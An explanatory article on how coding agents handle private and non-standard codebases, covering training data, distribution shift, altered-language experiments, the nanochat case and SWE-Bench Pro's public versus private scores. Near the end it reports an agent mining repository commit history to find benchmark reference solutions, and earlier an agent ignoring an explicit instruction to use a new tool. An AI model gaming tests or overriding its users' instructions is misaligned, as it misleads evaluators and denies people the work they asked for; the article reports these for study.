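# How coding agents perform in custom and non-standard development environments

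## What makes a development environment non-standard for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. For example, a developer asks it to "fix the rounding error on invoices", and the agent searches the project, changes some files, runs the tests and returns the edits for review.

A development environment is non-standard for a coding agent when its libraries, conventions, build tools or infrastructure differ from those common in public code. The models behind these agents learn most of what they know about programming from public code, which relies heavily on popular libraries, customary folder layouts and well-known test tools. Much working software is different. A game studio may have its own build system, a bank may run its code on servers that cannot reach the internet, and many companies have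 private libraries. The term "non-standard" implies nothing about quality, since an in-house build tool can be better than the popular one and still lead to mistakes by an agent whose training contained only the popular one.

### The model and its harness

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The program around it, the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and context and executes its commands. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four necessary parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for inspecting and changing the environment; a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's limited context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies, such as a limit on what it may run. Claude Code is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it. Programmers also use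 "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark and marks the results, though they usually call that an evaluation harness.

At each turn, the harness assembles a context from the request, its own standing instructions, and the files and command outputs so far. The model picks an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next turn. A local rule can affect the agent's choice only if it is in that context, either because the harness loads it or because the agent finds it.

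The choice of harness also affects how an agent behaves. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that developers now use specific harnesses in the later training of frontier models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change the available tools, how context is handled or when the agent loop stops, even if the model stays the same. An agent's habits therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and changing either may change them.

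### Where an agent's habits come from

The first source is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's training data in unusual detail. Code made up about 35 per cent of the 23.8 trillion training tokens, and the model was trained on each distinct piece of code 2.3 times on average. When the same file appeared in several repositories, the company kept the copy from the one with more stars and forks, which measure popularity on public code hosts. This choice affected which repository the file came from but not its contents, so it is only weak evidence of a tilt towards popular code. Reflection AI also removed some of the data in overrepresented languages and several kinds of file, including configuration formats. This matters more for unusual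 environments, because configuration files are one of the places where a project's differences from common practice appear.

The second source is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This needs repositories that run and reliable tests. Reflection AI built many of its tasks from past changes to real repositories. An agent worked out the dependencies and build steps, packed them into a reproducible container image, and wrote a checking program that had to fail before the change and pass after it. Other models then reviewed the tasks and rejected those whose tests had requirements that could not be determined from the task description and the visible repository, and those whose descriptions relied on discussions the agent could not access.

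This is sensible for training, since an unfair test gives a misleading reward. But it also means the model practises in environments where the build already works and every requirement is discoverable. In a workplace, a crucial requirement may be in a chat thread from two years ago.

Some published training-data pipelines openly select for ordinary repositories. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu et al., 2026) took only Python projects with a stable test runner, typically pytest run from the top folder, to avoid failures from "unusual build systems or non-standard test harnesses". *DockSmith* (2026) required at least 500 stars and 200 forks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) excluded projects that need external services, outbound network access, graphical interfaces or special hardware, and projects with 40,000 or more lines of Python. These three pipelines fed supervised fine-tuning,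 in which a model learns to imitate recorded runs, so they bear only indirectly on reinforcement learning, but they do show which repositories are easy to prepare.

The range of training tasks is growing. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) released 32,079 tasks for reinforcement learning from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages, though each task still needed a reproducible environment. To reduce the mismatch between training and actual use, the company behind the Cursor code editor trains its model in the same harness that customers use, on tasks meant to resemble their real sessions, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

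Both stages leave an agent with defaults, which are the choices it makes when its context contains nothing to the contrary, or nothing strong enough to change them. Microsoft's *When the model has never seen your code* (2026) uses the word only for technology that the training data included, and holds that a private library has no defaults to correct. The wider definition here covers private libraries too, because the agent still writes something, and by Microsoft's own description it borrows from the nearest public library. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), an experiment on what agents copy when they extend existing code, cautions that even a choice made without any relevant local example depends on the particular task, so it doesn't measure a model's general preference.

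### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training and those in which people use it. Let x stand for what the model has in its context at some step, and y for the action that would be right there. The pairs that occur in training follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Either factor can change between training and use.

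In covariate shift, the agent meets unfamiliar inputs because P(x) changes, but the rule that leads from input to right answer, P(y|x), stays the same. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests a similar case, in which a predictor learns to recognise correct programs in one language and then judges programs in another, using Python, C++ and Java. The programs look different, but a correct program is still one that solves the problem.

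In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so a familiar cue calls for a different answer. Suppose 95 per cent of the Python repositories in training that have a `tests` folder run their tests with pytest, so P(pytest | Python, `tests` folder) is 0.95. In a company where every team uses a home-made test runner, that probability is zero. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly will be wrong there every time if it relies on the folder alone. The folder also looks normal, so the agent has less reason to stop and search than it would with an unfamiliar language.

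How much of this counts as concept shift depends on how much context x includes. If x includes a line from the project's README that gives the correct test command, the right answer is much the same in training and in the company, because public repositories with such a line mostly use the command it gives. The company's practice conflicted only with what a weak cue suggested, so reading one more file can remove the conflict if somebody wrote the rule down.

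### Four layers, and an invented example

Tidewell, an invented example, is a billing service of about 2,000 lines of Python. Its tests run through a script called `./check`, which first starts a temporary database and loads sample accounts. Its settings are in a file called `tidewell.tbl`, which no public tool reads. An in-house library, `gatepost`, handles authentication by attaching a signed, single-use ticket to each request. Functions that can fail return a result object and never raise an exception. The build machines have no internet access and install packages from an internal mirror.

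| Layer | What it includes | A wrong default in Tidewell |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries and languages | Private libraries, rare frameworks, in-house languages | The agent writes an OAuth login flow (the common public standard) around `gatepost` |
| Conventions and architecture | Naming, error handling, which module may call which | The agent raises a `ValueError` where the project returns a result object |
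| Build tools and configuration | Test runners, build scripts, settings files | The agent runs `pytest` directly, without the database that the tests need |
| Operating system and infrastructure | Machines, networks, package sources, deployment | The agent tries to install a package from the public index |

These mistakes differ in how soon anyone notices them. The installation fails within minutes and leaves an error message. Running `pytest` also produces errors, but they are misleading. The agent sees failed database connections and may try to fix code that works. The login flow is a closest-match error, in which the agent treats an unfamiliar component as if it were the most similar well-known one. Microsoft describes such code as plausible because it uses the right function names and may even compile, though the article draws on a developer advocate's experience and reports no measurements.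 The `ValueError` is the hardest to notice because the function works, the tests may well pass, and only a reviewer who knows the project will object.

Tidewell is also ordinary in most respects. It is written in Python, it uses a database, and its tests are functions with assertions in them. Microsoft observes that proprietary technology in general tends to build on public foundations such as SQL or Kubernetes, so only part of it is unfamiliar. A codebase can therefore be non-standard in one layer and conventional in the other three. Private code can also be standard. A company website that uses a popular framework in the usual way may contain little that is unfamiliar to an agent, even if the agent has never seen its code.

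### Three causes that look alike

Agents perform differently from one repository to the next. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. It found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests took to resolve. In the same repositories, the between-repository variance was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. The repository characteristics the study measured did not explain this pattern.

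Benchmarks usually report a cruder measure, the resolve rate, which is the share of tasks for which the agent's change passes all the required tests. In common benchmarks, these include tests that failed before the change and must now pass, and tests that passed before and must still pass. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, stress that "resolved" means only that the benchmark accepted the run, and that a maintainer might still reject the change. This difference matters in non-standard environments because a resolve rate can miss the `ValueError` in Tidewell altogether.

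A failed task is even less informative about its cause, because the resolve rate scores every failure as zero. Suppose an agent working on Tidewell submits a change that breaks `./check`. It may not have known about the script because it never opened the file that mentions it. It may have read the line about `./check` but defaulted to `pytest` two steps later. Or it may have followed every local convention and failed because the task, a change to invoice rounding that touched six modules, was hard.

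The record of the agent's actions shows which files it opened and which commands it ran, which is enough to distinguish some of these cases. Experiments can distinguish more. If adding the missing rule to the context fixes the failure, the agent lacked information. If the agent has the rule and still uses the common pattern, its default is the more likely cause. If the agent also fails at the same change in a conventional copy of the project, the task itself is hard. Even careful experiments leave some doubt. *Precedent or Intent?* controlled which examples were available to the agents but could not establish which ones they attended to.

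Comparisons between public benchmarks and company work tend to vary the familiarity of the code, the size of the change and the detail of the instructions all at once. In Cursor's internal benchmark, drawn from its own engineers' sessions, the median task changes 181 lines and the median description is 390 characters long. The corresponding medians in the two public benchmarks it used for comparison are 7 to 10 lines and 1,185 to 3,055 characters. A lower score on Cursor's tasks could come from any of these differences. Difficulty alone has a large effect. On an earlier benchmark of recent bug fixes in public Python projects, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agent solved 48 per cent of the issues that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, and under 10 per cent of those that needed more than a hundred lines or three or more files. Models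 have improved a great deal since, but Shayanfar and colleagues still find, across six configurations of Claude and Qwen models, that agents tend to succeed where the change is less scattered and the affected code less central.

Size and age can make a codebase difficult without making it non-standard. The plotting library matplotlib dates from 2003 and has more than 260,000 lines of Python, but it is public, widely used and tested with pytest, while Tidewell is tiny and unusual in every layer. Zhang and colleagues found that agents resolved fewer issues in bigger repositories. Some small projects were also hard, and they suspected unusual build systems or complicated subject matter but tested neither explanation. The agent scored 23 per cent on large repositories from an older benchmark and 19 per cent on smaller, newer ones, which they read as a sign of overfitting to the familiar projects.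 It may be, but the familiar group had only 216 tasks, so the four-point gap could easily be chance.

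## Why do agents fall back on common patterns?

An agent working on Tidewell, the invented billing service, has to decide how to run the tests. Its training makes it likely to use `pytest`, but something in the repository may point to `./check`. Its choice depends on how much weight each influence has, which is easier to explain with a little probability.

### Prior odds and local cues

Bayes' rule, written with odds, is:

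posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one answer is compared with another before the agent sees a particular cue. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often that cue appears when the first answer is right as when the second is. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the agent sees the cue.

Suppose that in the Python projects a model learned from, `pytest` was the right command 99 times for every time a local script was. The prior odds for the script are 1 to 99. The agent lists the top folder and sees a file called `check`. This is a weak cue, because plenty of projects use that name for a script that checks formatting. If the name is ten times as common in projects that run their tests through a script as in projects that use `pytest`, the odds for the script rise to 10 to 99. The probability that `pytest` is the right command is still 99/109,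 or about 91 per cent.

Now the agent opens the file and finds that it starts a database, loads sample accounts and runs the tests. If the name and the contents together are 1,000 times as common in projects of that kind, the odds become 1,000 to 99 against `pytest`, and its probability drops to 99/1,099, or about 9 per cent.

These numbers are made up, but the same arithmetic applies to any others. A cue makes the local answer more likely than the common one only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the local answer, which are 99 to 1 here. Two independent cues with a ratio of 10 each would make the two answers about equally likely. If the prior odds had been 9,999 to 1, `pytest` would still have had a probability of 91 per cent, even with the script as a cue. Conventions that public code almost never breaks should therefore be the hardest to displace.

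An agent that runs `pytest` because it has seen only a file name is making a reasonable guess from poor information, but one that does so after reading the script has given too little weight to a decisive cue.

This is a model of behaviour, and nobody has shown that a neural network stores odds and multiplies them. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, discussed the mechanism with the podcaster Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thought networks might run something like a small learning procedure internally when they adapt to their context, but added that we don't know. He compared what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what is in its context to working memory. If that is right, a rule in the context should have a big advantage over a habit from training, and several experiments have tested whether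 it does.

### Changing the rules of Python

The cleanest way to test this is to give a model a cue that rules out the ordinary answer and see whether it gives that answer anyway. Python makes this easy because a program can reassign built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, the correct way to print the length of `x` is `len(print(x))`.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and put a line of this kind in front of each. They then compared the original function, which the added line had made wrong, with a correct version in which the two names were exchanged. Every model whose probabilities were available rated the wrong version as the likelier continuation every time. Probabilities were not available for the newer chat models, so the researchers showed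 them both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4 per cent of the time.

Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so scores this far below it mean that the models consistently chose the familiar code and were not just confused by the swap. In two families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, the larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly. Under the odds model, a larger model has a stronger prior because it knows ordinary Python better, and the weight of the swap line may not have grown at the same rate. The experiment did not test this explanation.

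Swapping `len` and `print` is an extreme test, because programmers hardly ever do it deliberately. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested a change that programmers do encounter, which is numbering the items in a list from one, as MATLAB and R do, instead of from zero. It told models about ThonPy, an invented language otherwise identical to Python, and asked them to predict the output of programs. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, was right on 73.5 per cent of programs under Python's rules and 24.8 per cent under ThonPy's.

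The study also tested whether the models had picked up the new rule at all, using very simple programs such as one that selects an item from a list. GPT-4 passed 90.9 per cent of these tests, so it could apply the rule in isolation, but it mostly failed to apply it throughout a longer program. GPT-3.5 passed only 25.9 per cent, so its poor results may show only that it never picked up the rule.

GPT-4 seemed to lose less accuracy when it had to write code than when it only had to predict code's output. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, fell from 87.4 to 68.2 per cent. But many of those solutions never use a list position, so they work under either rule. On the 53 problems where the ordinary solution breaks in ThonPy, the rate fell from 82.5 to 40.5 per cent. An average over all tasks can hide a large loss on the few that depend on the local rule, and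 the same is true of tests in real repositories.

Another result from the same study fits the idea that cues add up. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2 per cent of the time in ordinary base ten, but only 38.6 per cent of the time in base nine. With 16 worked examples, its base-nine score rose to 88.4 per cent, closing most of the gap, although the last few examples helped much less than the first few.

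The altered tasks in these experiments may simply have been harder. Someone who has always counted from zero needs an extra step to count from one, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always match the difficulty of the two versions.

### Later models and a better control

By 2025, the effect had shrunk a great deal in some models and hardly at all in others. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated the swapped-names test in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*. Among small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini chose the correct version 1.65 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 2.80 per cent, no better than GPT-4 two years earlier. DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.0 per cent on a tenth of the test set. Asking the OpenAI models to reason step by step was not enough, as it raised GPT-4.1 nano only to 14.35 per cent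 and GPT-4o mini to 1.90.

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of difficulty and familiarity. They gave models programs in a small language similar to C, along with a complete set of formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one variant, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In the other, letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual symbols. Models had to look up unfamiliar meanings in both variants, but only the swapped symbols had a well-known meaning to fall back on.

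| Model and type of program | Ordinary symbols (% correct) | Familiar symbols swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, short programs | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B, short programs | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini, short programs | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini, long generated programs | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long generated programs | 69 | 26 | 49 |

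The short programs have a median of 19 lines. The long ones, which a program generated at random, have a median of 794 lines and contain deeply nested loops and conditions. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the first three rows, because the models did better with an alphabet they had almost never seen than with `+` and `-`. Nor had they misunderstood the rules, since most of the models matched rules, including the altered ones, to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test.

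Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the supplied rules almost perfectly on short programs, so language models don't inevitably fall back on familiar meanings. On the long programs, it lost 20 points with new symbols and 43 with swapped ones. The 20-point loss roughly reflects the difficulty of applying unfamiliar rules to a difficult program, while the other 23 points seem to come from the conflict with what the model already knew. That extra loss depends on how the rules are presented, and was only 8 points when Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote them in a different formal notation, with smaller steps. QwQ 32B was even more sensitive. In that notation, it fell from 98 per cent to 7 per cent on short programs with swapped symbols, but still scored 86 per cent with new ones.

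The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. The models also had to work everything out in text, whereas a coding agent can run a program and see that `+` is subtracting. The pattern of failure still carries over to agents. A model can know a local rule and apply it correctly in a simple case, then stop following it in a long task, and this happens more often when a popular alternative exists.

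### The nanochat case

Karpathy gave the best-known account of agents falling back on common patterns in real work in his conversation with Patel. He had just released nanochat, which took him a little over a month to write. The repository has about 8,000 lines and covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. He used autocomplete throughout but found coding agents of little help.

Karpathy's example is training on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor has its own copy of the model, works through different data and computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's parameters. The processors must then combine their gradients so that the eight copies stay identical. In PyTorch, the popular library that nanochat uses, the usual way to do this is to wrap the model in a container called Distributed Data Parallel, or DDP, which synchronises the gradients automatically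 while the processors compute them. Karpathy didn't use DDP because he had written his own synchronisation routine inside the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the gradients to the parameters.

The agents kept trying to get him to use DDP. He said "they kept thinking I'm writing normal code, and I'm not." They also added error handling to code that he had deliberately based on a few simple assumptions, used outdated functions, and pushed the project towards the style of a large production system.

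The missing DDP container could easily mislead an agent. In most public code, a training program for eight processors that has no DDP and no obvious replacement has a serious bug, and a careful reviewer should say so. The only evidence that Karpathy's code didn't have this bug was a routine in a place where few people put it, so the agents' worry was a good inference from ordinary code. Their mistake looks like more than an oversight because, by Karpathy's account, they kept returning to the point. When Patel suggested that the models couldn't internalise that Karpathy had his own routine, Karpathy agreed that they "couldn't get past that".

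He concluded that agents are good at boilerplate and at things that appear often on the internet, but "not very good at code that has never been written before". He judged them not useful on balance for nanochat. He also expected AI to take longer to automate AI research than others predicted, partly because agents are weak at writing the new code that research needs.

Patel objected that the techniques in nanochat are mostly in published papers, and some are probably in public repositories too. Karpathy answered that the models have learned the techniques but not fully how to fit them into his repository, with its style and assumptions. On this account, nanochat combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, as in Tidewell.

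Two parts of the project did go well with agents: a report generator, which he called boilerplate, and a Rust rewrite of the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Plenty of public Rust code exists, which supports his explanation. But he also had a Python version that he understood completely, and tests to compare the two, so the rewrite could have succeeded because the agent's mistakes were easy to catch rather than because Rust code is common.

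This is one expert's recollection of the agents of autumn 2025, without logs or a count of failures. Karpathy said he often got decent answers when he pasted the entire repository into GPT-5 Pro, then the strongest model he used. That may be because the model was better or because it had all the code in context at once. He did not say whether the agents that complained about DDP had read the optimiser first, which logs would have shown.

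### A new tool with an old tool's name

The same thing happens when a project moves to a newer tool. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes tests for the team behind the SharePoint Framework, a toolkit for building extensions to SharePoint. For years, developers had started new projects with a generator based on Yeoman. The team was about to replace the generator with a new command-line program and wanted to know whether agents would use the new program.

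In tests with a new tool, the agent wrote the old Yeoman command from memory and carried on. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it concluded that they were being imprecise and used the old generator anyway. In one evaluation, the agent wrote in its reasoning that somebody might have released a standalone tool, but decided that the established one was still the standard approach.

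Microsoft attributes this to the amount of training material, since the old generator had ten years of tutorials, forum answers and repositories, while its replacement had about six months of announcements and documentation. That is plausible, but Microsoft's article doesn't name the model or give the number of runs, and its claim that a model's confidence is proportional to the volume of training data goes well beyond what the test showed. If the replacement appeared after the model's training ended, the agent would also have had no evidence from training that it existed.

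The article's remarks about names are more useful, and they fit the odds model. People might write a general description such as "the SharePoint CLI" to mean either the old generator or the new program, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and the prior odds barely move. Nobody who wants the old generator would write `spfx create`, the exact command for the new program, so that phrase should be a far stronger cue. Some of what looks like disobedience may therefore be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction. Microsoft recommends giving the exact command and stating that it replaces the old one.

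### When no correct default exists

Both options for the SharePoint generator could at least be described in public terms, but a private library's correct interface appears nowhere in the training data. Closest-match errors arise when agents work with such libraries.

Microsoft gives the example of an internal authentication library in which two services identify themselves to each other with short-lived certificates. An agent sees words such as "session" and "authentication" and treats the library as though it used OAuth. It supplies the client identifier and scope that OAuth needs instead of the two service names and certificate location that the library needs. Microsoft suggests that names, imports and the layout of the workspace determine which public library the agent imitates. The agent then tends to follow that library's other conventions too, including how to start a session, handle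 errors and name things.

Falling back on a common pattern can be worse than making a single wrong call, as Tidewell's `gatepost` shows. An agent that mistakes `gatepost`'s single-use tickets for OAuth tokens may store one, reuse it on the next request and write code to renew it when it expires. These steps are consistent with each other and sensible in an OAuth client, so a reviewer who doesn't know `gatepost` would find nothing odd.

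In the odds model, multiplying by a likelihood ratio only helps if the right answer is among the options, and here the real interface of `gatepost` isn't one of them until the agent has read something about it. A note like "this is not OAuth" makes the wrong answer less likely but doesn't supply the right one, so the agent may move to the next most similar library. To find the right interface, it needs the source code, an example or the documentation. The experiments with private libraries described later measure how much these help.

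Microsoft also proposes checking for the error by giving an agent a typical task that uses the library, without extra guidance, and seeing which public library the result resembles.

### Habits that travel between projects

The explanations so far trace the habit to the model's training, but a comparison of agents on two public projects suggests that the harness also contributes. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models on servers. In each task, the agent had to remove a performance bottleneck that a human expert had already fixed. An agent succeeded if it worked on the right part of the code and its result was no more than 5 per cent worse than the expert's. Another language model compared the agents' methods with the expert's.

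| Agent | Success on vLLM (39 tasks) | Success on SGLang (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRAE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 80.0% |
| TRAE-Agent with GPT-5 | 17.9% | 86.7% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5 | 20.5% | 80.0% |

On vLLM, Claude Code rarely used the expert's technique, preferring partial or alternative solutions, and had the best results. On SGLang, the other three agents often used the expert's technique, but Claude Code again did not, and it had the worst results. TRAE-Agent with GPT-5 used the expert's technique on vLLM more often than any other agent but had the worst results there, while on SGLang it had the best. Each agent seems to have taken the same approach to both projects, and whether that approach worked seems to have depended on the project.

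This result is only suggestive, because there were just 15 SGLang tasks and they may have been easier for any agent that took the expert's route. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more informative. The same model succeeded on 26.7 per cent of the SGLang tasks in one harness and 80.0 per cent in the other, so its training data cannot be the whole reason for what Claude Code did differently there. Both projects are also public and well known, so the result is weak evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar code.

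### Did the agent read the file?

A simpler explanation for much of this is that agents don't read enough. If an agent never opens the script that starts Tidewell's database, it has no reason to do anything except run `pytest`, and competing odds aren't needed to explain its choice.

That cannot explain the experiments with altered languages, where the prompt always included the rule. It could explain part of the nanochat case. The SharePoint agent had an explicit instruction, though it may have been ambiguous. ISO-Bench provides only limited evidence here. On vLLM, TRAE-Agent with GPT-5 worked on the right code in 34 of 39 tasks but succeeded in only 7, so finding the right place was not enough. However, the task description had already identified the bottleneck, and nothing indicates that the failures came from copying a common pattern. The agent may have failed simply because the engineering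 was difficult.

An agent's log can show whether it saw the rule. If it did and still broke the rule, a competing habit may be the cause, but the rule could also have been lost in a long context. Better evidence of a habit is that the agent breaks this rule but follows an equally simple one that conflicts with nothing popular. The two kinds of altered symbol in Thimmaiah and colleagues' experiment allow that comparison, and the same design would work in a repository. One could make two copies of Tidewell with the same sentence about `./check` in the README. The first would have a `tests` folder with files named as `pytest` expects, and the second would use a folder name and file format that no public test runner recognises. An agent that missed or forgot the sentence should do badly in both copies. An agent that used `./check` only in the second would be following the rule except where the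 familiar `pytest` layout interfered.

The agent's written reasoning can also help, as it did in the SharePoint tests, but it may leave out what determined the agent's choice.

The two explanations also overlap, because an agent with a strong default has less reason to check the documentation. Microsoft describes the SharePoint agent as confident enough to start without reading the current version. Training may encourage this, because the pipelines described earlier favour repositories where the usual commands work. In those repositories, an agent that reads the contributor guide first would seldom score higher than one that runs `pytest` immediately. No study cited here has measured this effect, so the link to training is a guess.

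Trying the common command first is often sensible. It takes a few seconds, and if it fails, the error is a strong new cue that sends the agent back to the repository. In Tidewell, the agent could eventually find `./check` this way, but not the rule about result objects, since breaking that rule produces no error.

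## How much worse do agents perform on private code?

The altered-Python experiments changed one rule at a time. The best available evidence on whole private codebases comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with both public and private projects. The four models that score highest on its private tasks score 5 to 16 percentage points lower on them than on the public tasks. It is much less certain how much of that drop comes from unfamiliar code.

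### The design of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public tasks from 11 public repositories. Another 858 come from 12 other public repositories, and Scale holds them back to check later whether models have overfitted to the public tasks. The last 276 come from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from early-stage startups. Scale publishes the scores on these tasks but not the code.

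The public repositories all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected the legal risk to keep this code out of commercial training data, but they could not confirm that it had.

In each task, the agent must reproduce the effect of a real change. The original solutions alter 107 lines across four files on average, and the benchmark excludes trivial edits.

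The private tasks are easier than ordinary private work for two reasons. Engineers packed every project into a container with its dependencies and build tools, so the tests run immediately. The agent also gets a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call. For Tidewell, this would mean giving the agent a working `./check` and a page of notes on what to write. The private tasks therefore mostly test how well agents handle unfamiliar source code, and provide little evidence about how they handle unusual builds or infrastructure.

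Removing the written requirements lowered both models' scores more than moving to private code did. When Deng and colleagues removed these requirements from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2. They attribute the drops to tests that reject valid solutions with unexpected names.

### Public and private scores

The 2025 scores below are from the launch paper, and the 2026 public scores are from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page. The 2026 private scores are from a copy of Scale's private leaderboard made on 14 September 2026 by Morph, which sells coding models and search tools. The 2025 entries in Morph's copy match the launch paper, but that doesn't verify the newer ones.

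| Model | Year | Public (%) | Private (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 ± 4.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 2026 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
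| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals. For a score p on n tasks, the usual formula for the margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin for the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. GPT-5.4 has a margin of 3.56 points on the public tasks and 6.03 on the private ones, so the margin on its gap is √(3.56² + 6.03²), or 7.0 points, and the gap could plausibly be from 9 to 23 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives a range from 2 points better on private code to 12 points worse, so its gap could be zero. The published margins for Muse Spark 1.1 are slightly narrower than the formula gives. Recalculating them widens the margin on its gap to 6.9 points, but the range still excludes zero.

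These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat every task as independent, but tasks from the same repository have a lot in common. Deng and colleagues found that every model failed more than 90 per cent of the tasks in some public repositories, while certain models solved over half the tasks in others. If resolve rates vary between repositories with a standard deviation of 15 points in both sets, and each repository supplies the same number of tasks, the choice of 11 public and 18 private repositories would by itself add a margin of about 11 points. With 18 different startups, the gap could easily have been half or twice as large.

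All eight models in the table did worse on the private tasks, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they were all tested on the same two sets of tasks. If the private set happens to be harder, every model will score lower on it.

A harder private test doesn't as easily explain why GPT-5.4 lost three times as many points as Claude Opus 4.6. Their gaps differ by 10.9 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the four scores are independent. That range barely excludes zero, and these are the largest and smallest of the four gaps from 2026, so chance could well account for much of the difference.

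### Turn limits and visible solutions

The two sets of scores also differ in how long the agents could work. Scale's current public leaderboard allows most models 250 agent turns with no cost limit, whereas the launch paper's capped runs stopped at 50 turns or two dollars. Morph compares Claude Sonnet 4's public score of 42.7 per cent with its private score of 9.1, a gap of almost 34 points. Under the cap, its public score was 17.6, so about 25 of the 34 points come from the larger budget. Morph's comparison for GPT-5 has the same problem, and it also pairs a public score at high reasoning effort with a private score that the launch paper lists under medium effort.

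The table above uses the capped public scores for 2025 to avoid this error. According to Morph, the four models from 2026 ran in the same harness, mini-swe-agent, on both the public and private tasks. But Morph doesn't give the turn limits for the private tasks, and a tighter limit there would exaggerate the gap.

A cap can also turn slow progress into failure. Deng and colleagues analysed failed runs on public tasks, with GPT-5 as the judge, and found that 73 per cent of GPT-5's own failures ended without a submitted solution. An agent that needs extra turns to find its way around an unfamiliar codebase may reach the limit without having made a wrong edit. Deng and colleagues published no such analysis for the private set, so nobody outside Scale can tell how many failures there came from closest-match errors, how many from broken conventions and how many from runs that ended too soon.

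The public containers also exposed the reference solutions, because they included each repository's full commit history. Morph describes a bug report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-swe-agent, used the history to find solutions in 21 of 100 public tasks. A separate audit by the company Datacurve flagged the same behaviour in more than 12 per cent of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4. Scale has not confirmed these figures or disclosed whether its leaderboard runs used the corrected harness.

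If the private containers had no such history, the leak raised only the public scores and made the gap look bigger than it was. Claude Opus 4.6's real gap would then be even smaller than 4.8 points. If the private containers had the same leak, both scores were too high, and the leak could have widened or narrowed the gap.

### The July 2026 audit

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 public Python tasks, with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's reason was contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or their solutions before the test. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after examining SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

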